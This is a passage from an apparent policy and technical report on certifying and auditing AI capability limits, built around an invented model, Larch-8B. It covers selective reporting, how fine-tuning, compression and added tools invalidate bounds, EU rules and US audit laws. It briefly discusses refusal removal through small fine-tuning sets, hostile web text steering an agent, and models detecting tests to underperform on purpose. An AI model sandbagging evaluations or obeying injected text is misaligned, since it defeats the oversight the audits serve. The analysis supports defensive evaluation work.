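All these methods show that a particular run took place, but not how many other runs the producer did. Suppose a model can break 10% of the programs in a large collection. In a test on 100 programs picked at random, it has about a 6% chance of breaking 5 or fewer. If the producer runs 20 such tests with different programs, the chance that at least one gives a score that low is 69%. The producer can then publish that test with a valid proof and not disclose the other 19.

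To prevent selective reporting, the producer can enter a plan in a public log before the test, with the hash of the weights, the test code, the settings and the number of runs. An outsider then supplies the random number that selects the programs. The recipient accepts only results that match the plan and treats a planned run with no result as a warning.

Keeping the test questions secret from the producer stops it from training the model to fail them, but the recipient usually can't see them either. The attestation gives only a hash of the test data, so the recipient can't tell from it whether the questions are irrelevant or far too hard. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so the recipient has to rely on their judgement.

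A proof of Larch-8B's score would also be equally valid if the testers had tried only a single plain prompt.

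## Keeping a bound valid when the model changes

A proof or attestation that a test ran as reported applies to one exact set of files, but people keep changing the model. Larch-8B's customers may compress it to fit a smaller GPU, train it on their own documents, or give it tools that its testers never tried. After such a change, some certified limits still hold, some need only a new calculation, and others need a new study.

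### What each change does to each bound

A limit can still hold after the hash changes. If the producer corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in the inference code, Larch-8B's root hash changes but every limit still holds. A limit can also fail without any change to the files. For example, if a user lets the model work on a task for ten times as long, it may exceed the cyber limit.

In the table, "holds" means the old limit is still true, "recompute" means someone has to run the formula again, and "lapses" means the new limit is unknown until someone tests the model. Merging means averaging the weights of models with the same shape.

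| Change | Memory | Operations | Serial depth | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Recompute: weights shrink, but some programs expand them again | Recompute: converting the weights takes extra work | Recompute: conversion adds steps to the path | Lapses: rounding changes the model's answers |
| Fine-tuning | Holds: the tables of weights keep their sizes | Holds for each token: the multiplications are the same | Holds: same layers, though some definitions need the text to stay readable | Lapses: training can add skills or remove refusals |
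| Adapter | Recompute: it adds small tables of weights | Recompute: it adds small multiplications | Recompute: its two tables work one after the other | Lapses: an adapter can carry a new skill |
| Merging | Holds: an average has the same shape | Holds for each token: same shape, same multiplications | Holds: same layers in the same order | Lapses: no rule predicts the result from the parents' scores |
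| Distillation | Recompute: the new model has its own size | Recompute: its own configuration sets the number | Recompute: it has its own layers | Lapses: its weights are new, even if it is usually weaker |
| New system prompt or tool | Holds for the model if the text limit stays the same: the tool needs its own limit | Recompute: tool calls add passes and work outside the model | Holds for the model: prompts and results are readable text | Lapses: a tool can supply what the model lacks |
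| Longer context | Recompute: the cache grows with every token | Recompute: each token has more to compare | Recompute: comparing more tokens adds a few steps | Lapses: the model can keep track of longer tasks |
| Larger inference budget | Holds if attempts run one at a time: each needs the same space | Recompute: more tokens need more passes | Holds: every written token ends the unwritten path | Lapses: more attempts and longer work raise scores |

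A single change can break one limit and barely affect another. If Larch-8B has the same shape as Llama-3.1-8B, doubling its context to 65,536 tokens doubles the cache from 4.3 to 8.6 gigabytes. This raises total memory use to about 26 gigabytes, above the certified 22. The model's serial depth, calculated with the Redwood formula, rises only from 2,560 steps to 2,592.

Adapters usually add little to resource use. For example, an adapter made of two small tables, one with 16 rows and the other with 16 columns, adds 131,072 weights to a table of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. The producer can also merge the adapter into the original table in advance, which leaves the resource limits unchanged.

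The change in the last row of the table is easy to overlook because the files stay the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, capped at 2.5 million tokens per task, succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in a set of hacking exercises. When the testers removed the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

### When the old budget already covers the change

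A capability claim that allows for further training can survive some fine-tuning. Suppose the claim is that nobody with budget $b$ can raise the score of model $M$ above $B$, and a customer then spends $c$ turning $M$ into $M'$. Anyone who spends another $b-c$ on $M'$ has, in effect, used a method on $M$ that costs $b$ in total. The original claim covers that method, so

$$\text{score}(A, M') \le B \quad \text{for every } A \text{ with } \text{cost}(A) \le b - c.$$

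The cyber claim for Larch-8B sets a 20% limit for attackers who have 200 expert hours and $50,000. If a customer spends 40 expert hours and $10,000 fine-tuning the model, the limit still covers attackers who have 160 hours and $40,000. The budget shrinks because an attacker who gets the customer's version doesn't have to repeat that work.

The customer also has to stay within the claim's other conditions. The claim for Larch-8B excludes help from other AI models, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model. A company that spends 2 million dollars on fine-tuning can't use the argument. If the testing firm misjudged what 50,000 dollars of training could achieve, the claim about the customer's version contains the same mistake.

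### How much fine-tuning it takes

A limit measured with the model's refusals in place is the easiest to break. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how well models resist tampering, cites studies in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals, and others in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards. An ordinary customer could therefore break such a limit by accident. Keeping the weights secret doesn't remove the problem if the provider sells fine-tuning, because customers can disguise harmful training data well enough to get past the provider's filters.

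Removing safeguards can take very little data, such as the 51 training requests that *The Safety Gap Toolkit* supplies for the purpose. Larch-8B's testers avoided this weakness by removing the model's refusals before they measured anything, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it.

Teaching a model knowledge it never learned should take more work than removing its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) attacked models trained on data filtered to exclude hazardous biology. It used more training examples and steps than the earlier studies it lists, and its models appeared to resist more fine-tuning than any of those studies had tried.

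*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes what such results mean, arguing that the information missing from a model doesn't determine how many training steps an attacker needs. That number also depends on how the model's output responds to changes in its weights, which can differ between two models that behave identically.

For example, suppose one version of a one-weight model computes its output as $y = w$ with $w = 1$, and another computes $y = v/10$ with $v = 10$. Both give 1. An attacker wants to raise the output, and each training step moves the weight by 0.1 times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. In the first version, $w$ moves by 0.1 and the output rises by 0.1. In the second, $v$ moves by only 0.01 and the output rises by 0.001. The second version seems 100 times as resistant, but an attacker can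 remove the difference by taking steps 100 times as large.

The paper made an unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one by changing how its weights were expressed, without removing any knowledge. It concludes that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for how the weights are expressed. The result is recent, and other researchers may yet challenge it. For now, a certificate shouldn't express its training budget as a number of steps, and its testers should let the attacker choose the step size and adapt the attack to the model. Unless they do, filtered training data isn't a good reason for a smaller margin.

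### What compression does to a score

Compression seems to change general ability only slightly. Solberg's 8-bit and integer copies of Qwen2.5-32B lost at most 1.4 percentage points in general knowledge and school mathematics. Those results don't show how compression affects hacking or biology scores, or what happens at 4 bits, where the rounding is much coarser.

A compressed copy might score higher on a dangerous task than the original. Suppose a weight was 0.32 and the producer's safety training moved it to 0.34. If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the training's effect on that weight disappears. If safety training suppressed an ability through many such small changes, compression could bring part of the ability back. A limit measured after the safety training might then be too low for the copy. An attested compression step would show which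 model the copy came from, but not whether compression had restored any of the ability.

Retesting a compressed copy takes less work than the first study because the testers have already found the best prompts and tools. Larch-8B's testing firm could test a 4-bit copy with its strongest set-up and the same 100 programs. If the copy broke 8 of them instead of 6, the statistical limit would rise from 11.5% to about 14%. The firm could keep the 20% limit, but its margin for better methods would shrink from 8.5 points to 6. It should also check whether its prompts still suit the copy, because a method tuned to the original may work less well on different weights.

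### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack, The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It starts with the attacker already inside a small company network that has no active defenders. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

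Suppose a certificate for the first checkpoint had limited its success rate. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate $p$ at which 3 or fewer successes in 10 attempts would happen only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{3} \binom{10}{i} p^i (1-p)^{10-i} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.61.$$

The upper limit is 61%, about twice the measured rate, because ten attempts provide little evidence. The newer checkpoint's rate of 60% falls just below that limit but doesn't confirm it, because the limit applied only to the first checkpoint. The newer checkpoint's own upper limit is 85%.

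These ten attempts also don't prove that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, the newer one would still get at least 6 of the 9 successes in the 20 attempts about 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, a tester would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that would be expensive.

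AISI's second simulation provides clearer evidence against reusing the first checkpoint's result. That checkpoint couldn't complete an attack called Cooling Tower, but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A certificate stating that Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower would therefore be false for the newer checkpoint, even if it had succeeded only once. AISI concludes that its estimates can change meaningfully between versions of the same model, even without a new release.

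Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Without a hash to identify the tested checkpoint, a partner who looked up the results for "Mythos Preview" could have found the earlier checkpoint's results and wrongly assumed that they applied to the newer one.

Both results also depend on the token budget. AISI found that the first checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even the 61% limit wouldn't cover an attacker who used more than that.

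### Similarly safe or safer

Repeating every study for every version would be wasteful, so regulators have tried to define when a producer can rely on an earlier study. The EU's Code of Practice gives producers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) used the term "safe originator models", and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which is based mainly on that draft, has a heading for "safely derived models". The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, instead compares a "similarly safe or safer model" with a "safe reference model", and the new model doesn't have to be derived from the reference model.

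The comparison applies to one type of risk at a time, such as cyber attacks. A model qualifies under three conditions:

- The producer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- Its scores on light benchmarks, for both general ability and the specific danger, are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The producer may ignore small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
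- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think that it has risen.

The producer must also leave a margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. In return, it can skip independent outside evaluations for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the producer has identified, the producer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its safety report.

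These conditions work best for a weaker relative of a tested model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little more to do for those two. This seems reasonable as long as the smaller models score clearly lower, because a large gap leaves room for errors in the benchmarks.

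The case is weaker for a new checkpoint with about the same score. Suppose the old and new versions each solve 50 of 100 tasks, and each gets a separate random set. At 95% confidence, the new version's true success rate could still be nearly 12 points higher than the old one's. Giving both versions the same tasks would narrow the range, but wouldn't help if the tasks were too easy. Mythos Preview solves all six of the longest tasks in AISI's shorter exercises on every attempt, so a better version couldn't score higher on them. Only harder tests, such as the network simulations, could show the improvement.

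The reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment itself. This seems to prevent a producer from comparing each version only with the one before, which would allow ten rises of 2 points to add up to 20 without a new study. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without that assessment, provided the producer knows enough about it and has no reason to consider it unsafe. Such a model may have no earlier limit to carry over.

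Reusing a certificate's numerical limit therefore requires stricter conditions than the Code's. The producer should test both versions with the same elicitation effort on the same tasks, which should be hard enough that neither version solves nearly all of them. It should then raise the old limit by the most that the new version could be better, given the uncertainty in the measured difference. If the old limit was 20% and the new version could be 5 points better, the new limit is 25%.

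### The one-third rule for other people's models

Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified model as its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission presumes this if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

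The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will cross this threshold only in exceptional circumstances. For most models, a company that crosses it has duties only for its own changes. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the company must meet all the systemic-risk obligations if the original model has systemic risk.

This rule is almost no help in judging whether a capability limit still holds. Suppose the producer trained Larch-8B on 15 trillion tokens, which took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The threshold is a third of that, $2.4 \times 10^{23}$, which is enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Training it for ten passes over 51 requests of 1,000 tokens each takes about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold. That could be enough to remove the model's refusals, but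 the company that made the change wouldn't become the provider under the presumption.

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original producer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the producer does after the main training run, including fine-tuning after release, counts as part of the same model. Two checkpoints can therefore legally be the same model but still need separate capability limits. The rule is a sensible way to spare small companies from heavy legal duties, but certifiers can't use it to decide when to retest a model.

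### When to test again

The final Code of Practice gives a better list of triggers. A producer must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety has been materially weakened. The European Commission gives these examples, among others:

- further training, new tools or a larger inference budget has materially changed what the model can do;
- people are using the model in materially different ways or building it into different systems;
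- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- better test methods have appeared, or new evidence suggests that the old tests don't reflect real use.

If the producer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the model. It must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine its case. A capability certificate could state such conditions as numbers. For example, Larch-8B's testing firm could promise to retest if anyone reports a method that stays within the budget and breaks more than 12% of the programs. That threshold is just above the statistical limit for the firm's own method, so such a report would suggest, before anyone reached 20%, that the margin was shrinking.

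The Code calls for lighter tests between full assessments, at chosen points such as after a certain amount of time or extra training computation. These tests could catch an improvement like the one between the two Mythos checkpoints if they were hard enough.

### Expiry and withdrawal

Triggers work only if someone notices them, so a capability claim also needs the expiry date included in its form. The Code requires an updated report at least every six months for a producer's most capable models, the same period as for Larch-8B's cyber claim. But it waives that update if the model hasn't changed. A capability certificate shouldn't have this exception, because attackers can find better methods for an unchanged model and keep them secret.

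There is no good measurement of how fast those methods improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. But AISI gives each new model the same simple set-up to make them comparable, so the figure doesn't show how much more people learn to get out of one fixed model. A testing firm could measure that by retesting a few old models every six months with the latest methods. If their scores rose quickly, the firm should issue certificates for shorter periods.

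If somebody breaks the limit before the certificate expires, the testing firm has to withdraw it. To make sure recipients find out, the firm could sign a short statement every week that the certificate is still valid, and recipients would reject any certificate without a statement from the past week. Nobody could then hide a withdrawal for more than a week, whereas an attacker, or a seller with unsold stock, could hide a notice on a web page by blocking the page or showing an old copy. However, an ordinary failure at the firm could make sound certificates unusable.

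Withdrawing a certificate also has to affect the certificates that rely on it. If a limit for a 4-bit copy of Larch-8B was carried over from the 16-bit model, the copy's certificate should include the hash of the original certificate, so that software can find the copy's certificate when the original is withdrawn. Under the Code, a producer whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. That may be a fair deadline for new tests, but recipients shouldn't rely on the limit in the meantime. The firm could suspend the dependent certificate immediately and restore it if the copy passes its own tests.

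## Deciding whether to accept a certificate

Suppose an IT company wants to use the invented model Larch-8B to look for flaws in its customers' software. The model's certificate gives a memory limit of 22 gigabytes and a cyber limit of 20%, and the company must decide how much to rely on each limit.

### The procedure

The company can work through seven steps. The first two are quick, so it can reject an unsuitable claim before studying the evidence.

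1. Match the artefact. Hash the files, compare the result with the root hash in the certificate, and look for extra files. If the hashes differ, find out what changed or stop.
2. Compare the scope with the intended use, field by field.
3. Run the checker on the evidence.
4. List the trusted base.
5. Judge the test and the people who ran it.
6. Look for expiry and withdrawal. Repeat this step while the model is in use, because the issuer can withdraw a claim at any time.
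7. Decide on each claim separately. Accept it, accept it for a narrower use, or refuse it.

### One certificate, two decisions

The company plans to run Larch-8B on a 24-gigabyte GPU. The assistant will read source code, search the web for known attacks and query a larger hosted model for guidance. The company worries that hostile text on a web page could make the assistant attack a customer. The company's own rule allows an assistant to run unsupervised only if it can break at most 25% of the programs it might attack.

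The files match the root hash, so the company moves on to the scope.

| Condition | Certificate | Company's plan | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 16 bits | 16 bits | Yes |
| Requests at once (memory claim) | One | One | Yes |
| Length of text | 32,768 tokens | At most 20,000 | Yes |
| Programs (cyber claim) | C programs from a public collection | Customers' C programs | Only if they resemble the collection |
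| Internet (cyber claim) | None | Web search | No |
| Other AI models (cyber claim) | None | A larger hosted model | No |

The new tools don't affect the memory claim. Search results reach the model as ordinary text, which counts towards the token limit, and the search program runs on the computer's main processor. The company runs the producer's script and gets 22 gigabytes. It then gives the model a full-length text and measures 21 gigabytes. A reading of 23 would have disproved the limit, but one run can't prove it, so the company still has to trust that the formula describes the inference program correctly. It accepts the claim because 22 gigabytes fit on its GPU.

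The cyber claim fails at the second step. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that seemingly modest changes, such as enabling a new tool, can materially alter how much harm a system can do. Here, the assistant might find a published attack online or have the larger model write one. The company can't correct for this by adding a few points to the limit, because the certificate doesn't show how much the tools help. A valid signature and a skilled testing firm don't solve the problem, because the firm tested a different system.

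The company can refuse the claim and still use the model. It could supervise the assistant as if there were no cyber limit, or pay for a test of the whole system. It would be sensible for the company to start with a small test of its own. At 10 dollars an attempt, 100 attempts with the tools cost 1,000 dollars. If the assistant breaks 40 of the 100 programs, its true success rate is almost certainly above 25%, and the company can drop the plan for unsupervised use. If it breaks only 10, the company has learned less, because an attacker might know better methods.

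The company could also remove both tools, which would bring its plan back within most of the claim's conditions. It would then check the testing firm's signature and recalculate the statistical limit of 11.5% from the 6 successes in 100. It would still have to trust four things that no program can check: that its customers' programs resemble the collection, that the logs are complete and haven't been falsified, that the firm used its budget well, and that a margin of 8.5 points is enough. The claim also expires on 1 March 2027, so the company needs a plan in case the firm doesn't renew it.

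### How genuine results can mislead

A producer can make a model look weak without falsifying any answers, for example by testing it on a narrow set of programs. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 programs, of which 700 have modern memory protection. The model breaks 1% of the protected programs and 25% of the others, or 8.2% overall. A producer who tests only protected programs can report 1%, with a valid proof for every answer. A customer with old, unprotected software would greatly underestimate its risk if it overlooked that restriction. An outsider should therefore choose the collection and draw programs from it at random, and the report should give separate results for each main type of program.

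The producer can also publish only the lowest score from many runs, as in the earlier example of 20 tests on a model with a 10% success rate. If the model broke 4 programs out of 100 in the lowest-scoring run, that run alone would give a 95% upper limit of 8.9%, which is below the true rate of 10%. A recipient who knows there were 20 runs can require 99.75% confidence from each one, so that the 20 risks of error, at 0.25% each, total at most 5%. The limit then rises to 12.9%. Seeing every result is better, because the runs together would show about 200 successes in 2,000 attempts, which gives a limit of about 11%.

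If the producer registers the test in advance and an outsider draws the programs afterwards, the producer can't benefit from a lucky run. But the producer could still practice privately to find which prompts and tools make the model perform worst, then register those. The outsider therefore needs to choose the set-up as well, or be free to try others.

A complete log of runs would expose the practice, but completeness is hard to prove because a 1,000-dollar test is too small to stand out in a large company's computing records. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests random checks of internal logs, protected channels for employees to report problems, and rewards for whistleblowers. It also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do. A recipient can apply the same rule to a producer who won't say how many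 tests it ran.

Keeping the test items secret, so that the producer can't train the model to fail them, also hides them from the recipient. A tester could solve this by publishing half of the items after the test and keeping the rest secret for the next one. If the model then did much worse on the published items than on equally difficult secret ones, the recipient would have reason to suspect that the producer had trained it to fail.

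Secret test items don't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Testers can make their tasks look like ordinary use, but they also need access to the model's internal activity and training records to look for deliberate underperformance.

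Finally, a producer may withhold a whole study. For example, it could hire three testing firms and publish only the report with the lowest limit. It could also send the auditor its best-behaved model while customers use another. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of studies that use their private information. To prevent a producer from withholding a study, the testing firm could log each contract when it signs it and insist on publishing the result whatever it finds.

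### Who can vouch for the rest

The recipient also has to consider who decided that the testing was thorough enough and what they stood to gain or lose.

The producer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Banning payments that depend on the result removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor that gets most of its income from one client still has a reason to keep that client happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosing financial relationships, using standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and imposing waiting periods on staff who move between auditors and AI companies. For the most demanding audits, it recommends funding from a source other than the audited company.

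Certificate recipients could provide some of the pressure for audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that, without government mandates, business customers and insurers could push AI companies towards audits by requiring them. Insurers would be useful allies because they lose money if an audit misses a serious risk.

Liability gives the auditor a reason to test thoroughly. A customer usually has no contract with the auditor, so it may have no claim when a limit turns out to be false. The customer could ask the producer or the auditor for a warranty that pays out if somebody breaks the limit within the stated budget before the certificate expires. However, a liable auditor might set the limit so high that customers learn little from it, or refuse to certify capable models at all.

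### AVERI's assurance levels

How much an auditor can discover depends on its access. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, he and colleagues at AVERI and elsewhere propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor can be in its conclusion. It is not a safety grade, because an auditor can be confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

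| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems in systems it didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
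| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware attestation, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

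Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

For a capability limit, the difference between the two lowest levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, matters. An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This result can't support a limit that covers 200 expert hours and further training, because the auditor could have missed abilities that take more effort to draw out. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, investigates whether the model is underperforming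 on purpose, and checks that the audited model is the one in service. It can also catch a company that published only its favourable results. A recipient who relies on a cyber limit for a closed model should want at least an AAL-2 audit.

The levels fit open models less well. The firm that tested Larch-8B had its weights, which is deeper access than AAL-1 requires. But the firm may have seen none of the producer's training records or earlier test results, in which case it couldn't have ruled out selective reporting. A certificate should list what the auditor could examine as well as give a level.

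Brundage and colleagues also think an audit should cover a whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. For example, a company might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, which a certificate for one set of files can't reveal.

### Audit laws in the United States

As of December 2026, no American requirement to audit the most advanced models is in force. The first will come from Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual audits starting a year later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, although, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

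The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and it requires audits of developers of such models with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Larch-8B took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold, so it would be exempt. A developer covered by the law has to write a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor has to sign the report.

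Such an audit could find that a developer ran every test it promised, but it wouldn't necessarily establish a limit on what the model can do, because a developer that promised weak tests could pass. Readers may also miss important details, because the developer can redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law gives state officials no explicit right to an unredacted copy, and it remains to be seen how the published reports will affect downstream customers.

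Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Illinois law and up to $3 million for later ones. False statements count as violations. But a customer can't sue under the law, and a developer isn't liable for a false statement about risk if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary system in which the state designates qualified auditors as independent verification organisations. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess but bans fees that depend on the result. The agency must have a procedure for suspending or removing auditors, and must consider grounds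 such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and security lapses.

The agency also has to state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model. A designated auditor's signature would therefore show a recipient that the state considered the auditor competent, but not that it had confirmed the findings. If a model causes harm, a court may consider an audit done under these standards, but the audit isn't conclusive.

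A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), no one may then sell or conduct the audits the law covers without being on the register. People can report misconduct, and auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. A recipient could check the register as part of judging the analyst.

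DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would go further by having the government license auditors for large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system.

### The Commission's powers and the September pledges

The EU relies more on the regulator's own access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, order a producer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

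In the United States, the federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord calls for technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives both sets of reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single test method, but the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

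Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. An evaluator inside the company could notice failed tests and unreported runs that a visitor would miss. But a customer would still need a signed finding about a particular model, and would want to know whether the evaluator was free to publish unfavorable findings.

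### No portable certificate yet

None of these laws or pledges recognises a certificate that travels with a model and that a second company can rely on in place of its own assessment. Some of them allow narrower kinds of reuse:

- Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. The rule covers the developer's own duties, so a customer gains nothing from it.
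- California's SB 813 tells the state agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. This reduces duplicate paperwork within the scheme.
- The EU's Code of Practice lets a producer rely on an earlier study of a comparable model under certain conditions. The AI Act also provides for formal certificates for some high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models.

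Illinois comes closest to requiring a suitable format. Large developers there must publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments "to facilitate verification of model claims". If the state also required a hash, an elicitation budget and an expiry date, software could compare the claims with a customer's intended use. Until a law gives such claims legal effect, a customer who wants to rely on one needs a contract.

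### More safety or false confidence

Supporters of certificates can point out that most recipients would otherwise have only the producer's word. Outsiders can also disprove a precise limit, unlike a vague assurance such as "we take security seriously". If the claim "Larch-8B breaks at most 20% of these programs within this budget" proved wrong, the testing firm's reputation would suffer.

But people may remember the limit and forget the conditions. A sales brochure might shorten the claim to "certified low cyber risk", and a customer might then add a web browser without checking whether the certificate still applies. Producers may also prefer to certify whatever is easy to prove. A model could come with flawless evidence about its memory use and serial depth but none about whether it has dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour audits, warn that auditing could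 become a box-ticking exercise.

Critics could argue that the effort should go into direct access and repeated testing rather than certificates. A recipient who tests the model with its own tools learns about the system it will use, and a regulator with full access doesn't have to accept the producer's choice of test. Retesting also reveals new attack methods that an older certificate can't include. This argument is strongest for open models.

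A quick test by a non-expert may produce a reassuringly low score only because the tester didn't try hard. If 1,000 companies each spent $1,000 on the same basic test, they would together spend a million dollars, roughly the lowest estimate for one AAL-2 audit, and mostly repeat one another's work. They would probably learn more by sharing a single deep study, and each company could then test only what it had changed.

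A company can estimate whether its own test is worth the money. Let $q$ be the chance that the certified limit is false for its intended use, $r$ the chance that the test would reveal this, $H$ the loss it could then avoid, and $C$ the cost of the test. The test is worthwhile if

$$q \times r \times H > C.$$

With a 10% chance of a false limit, a test that would reveal half of such errors, and a possible loss of 200,000 dollars, the company should be willing to spend up to 10,000 dollars on the test. If it adds tools that the certificate excludes, $q$ may rise to 50% or more. At 50%, the same test would be worth up to 50,000 dollars. The estimates of $q$ and $r$ are guesses, but to make them the company has to consider how far its use differs from the one the testers examined.

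For the memory claim, a certificate can replace almost all of the customer's work, because the customer can repeat the calculation in minutes. For the cyber claim, the customer can skip the basic study if the testing was deep and independent, but still has to test any tools it adds. Where an error could kill many people, a regulator should have direct access even if the certificate looks sound, because the people at risk never agreed to rely on it.
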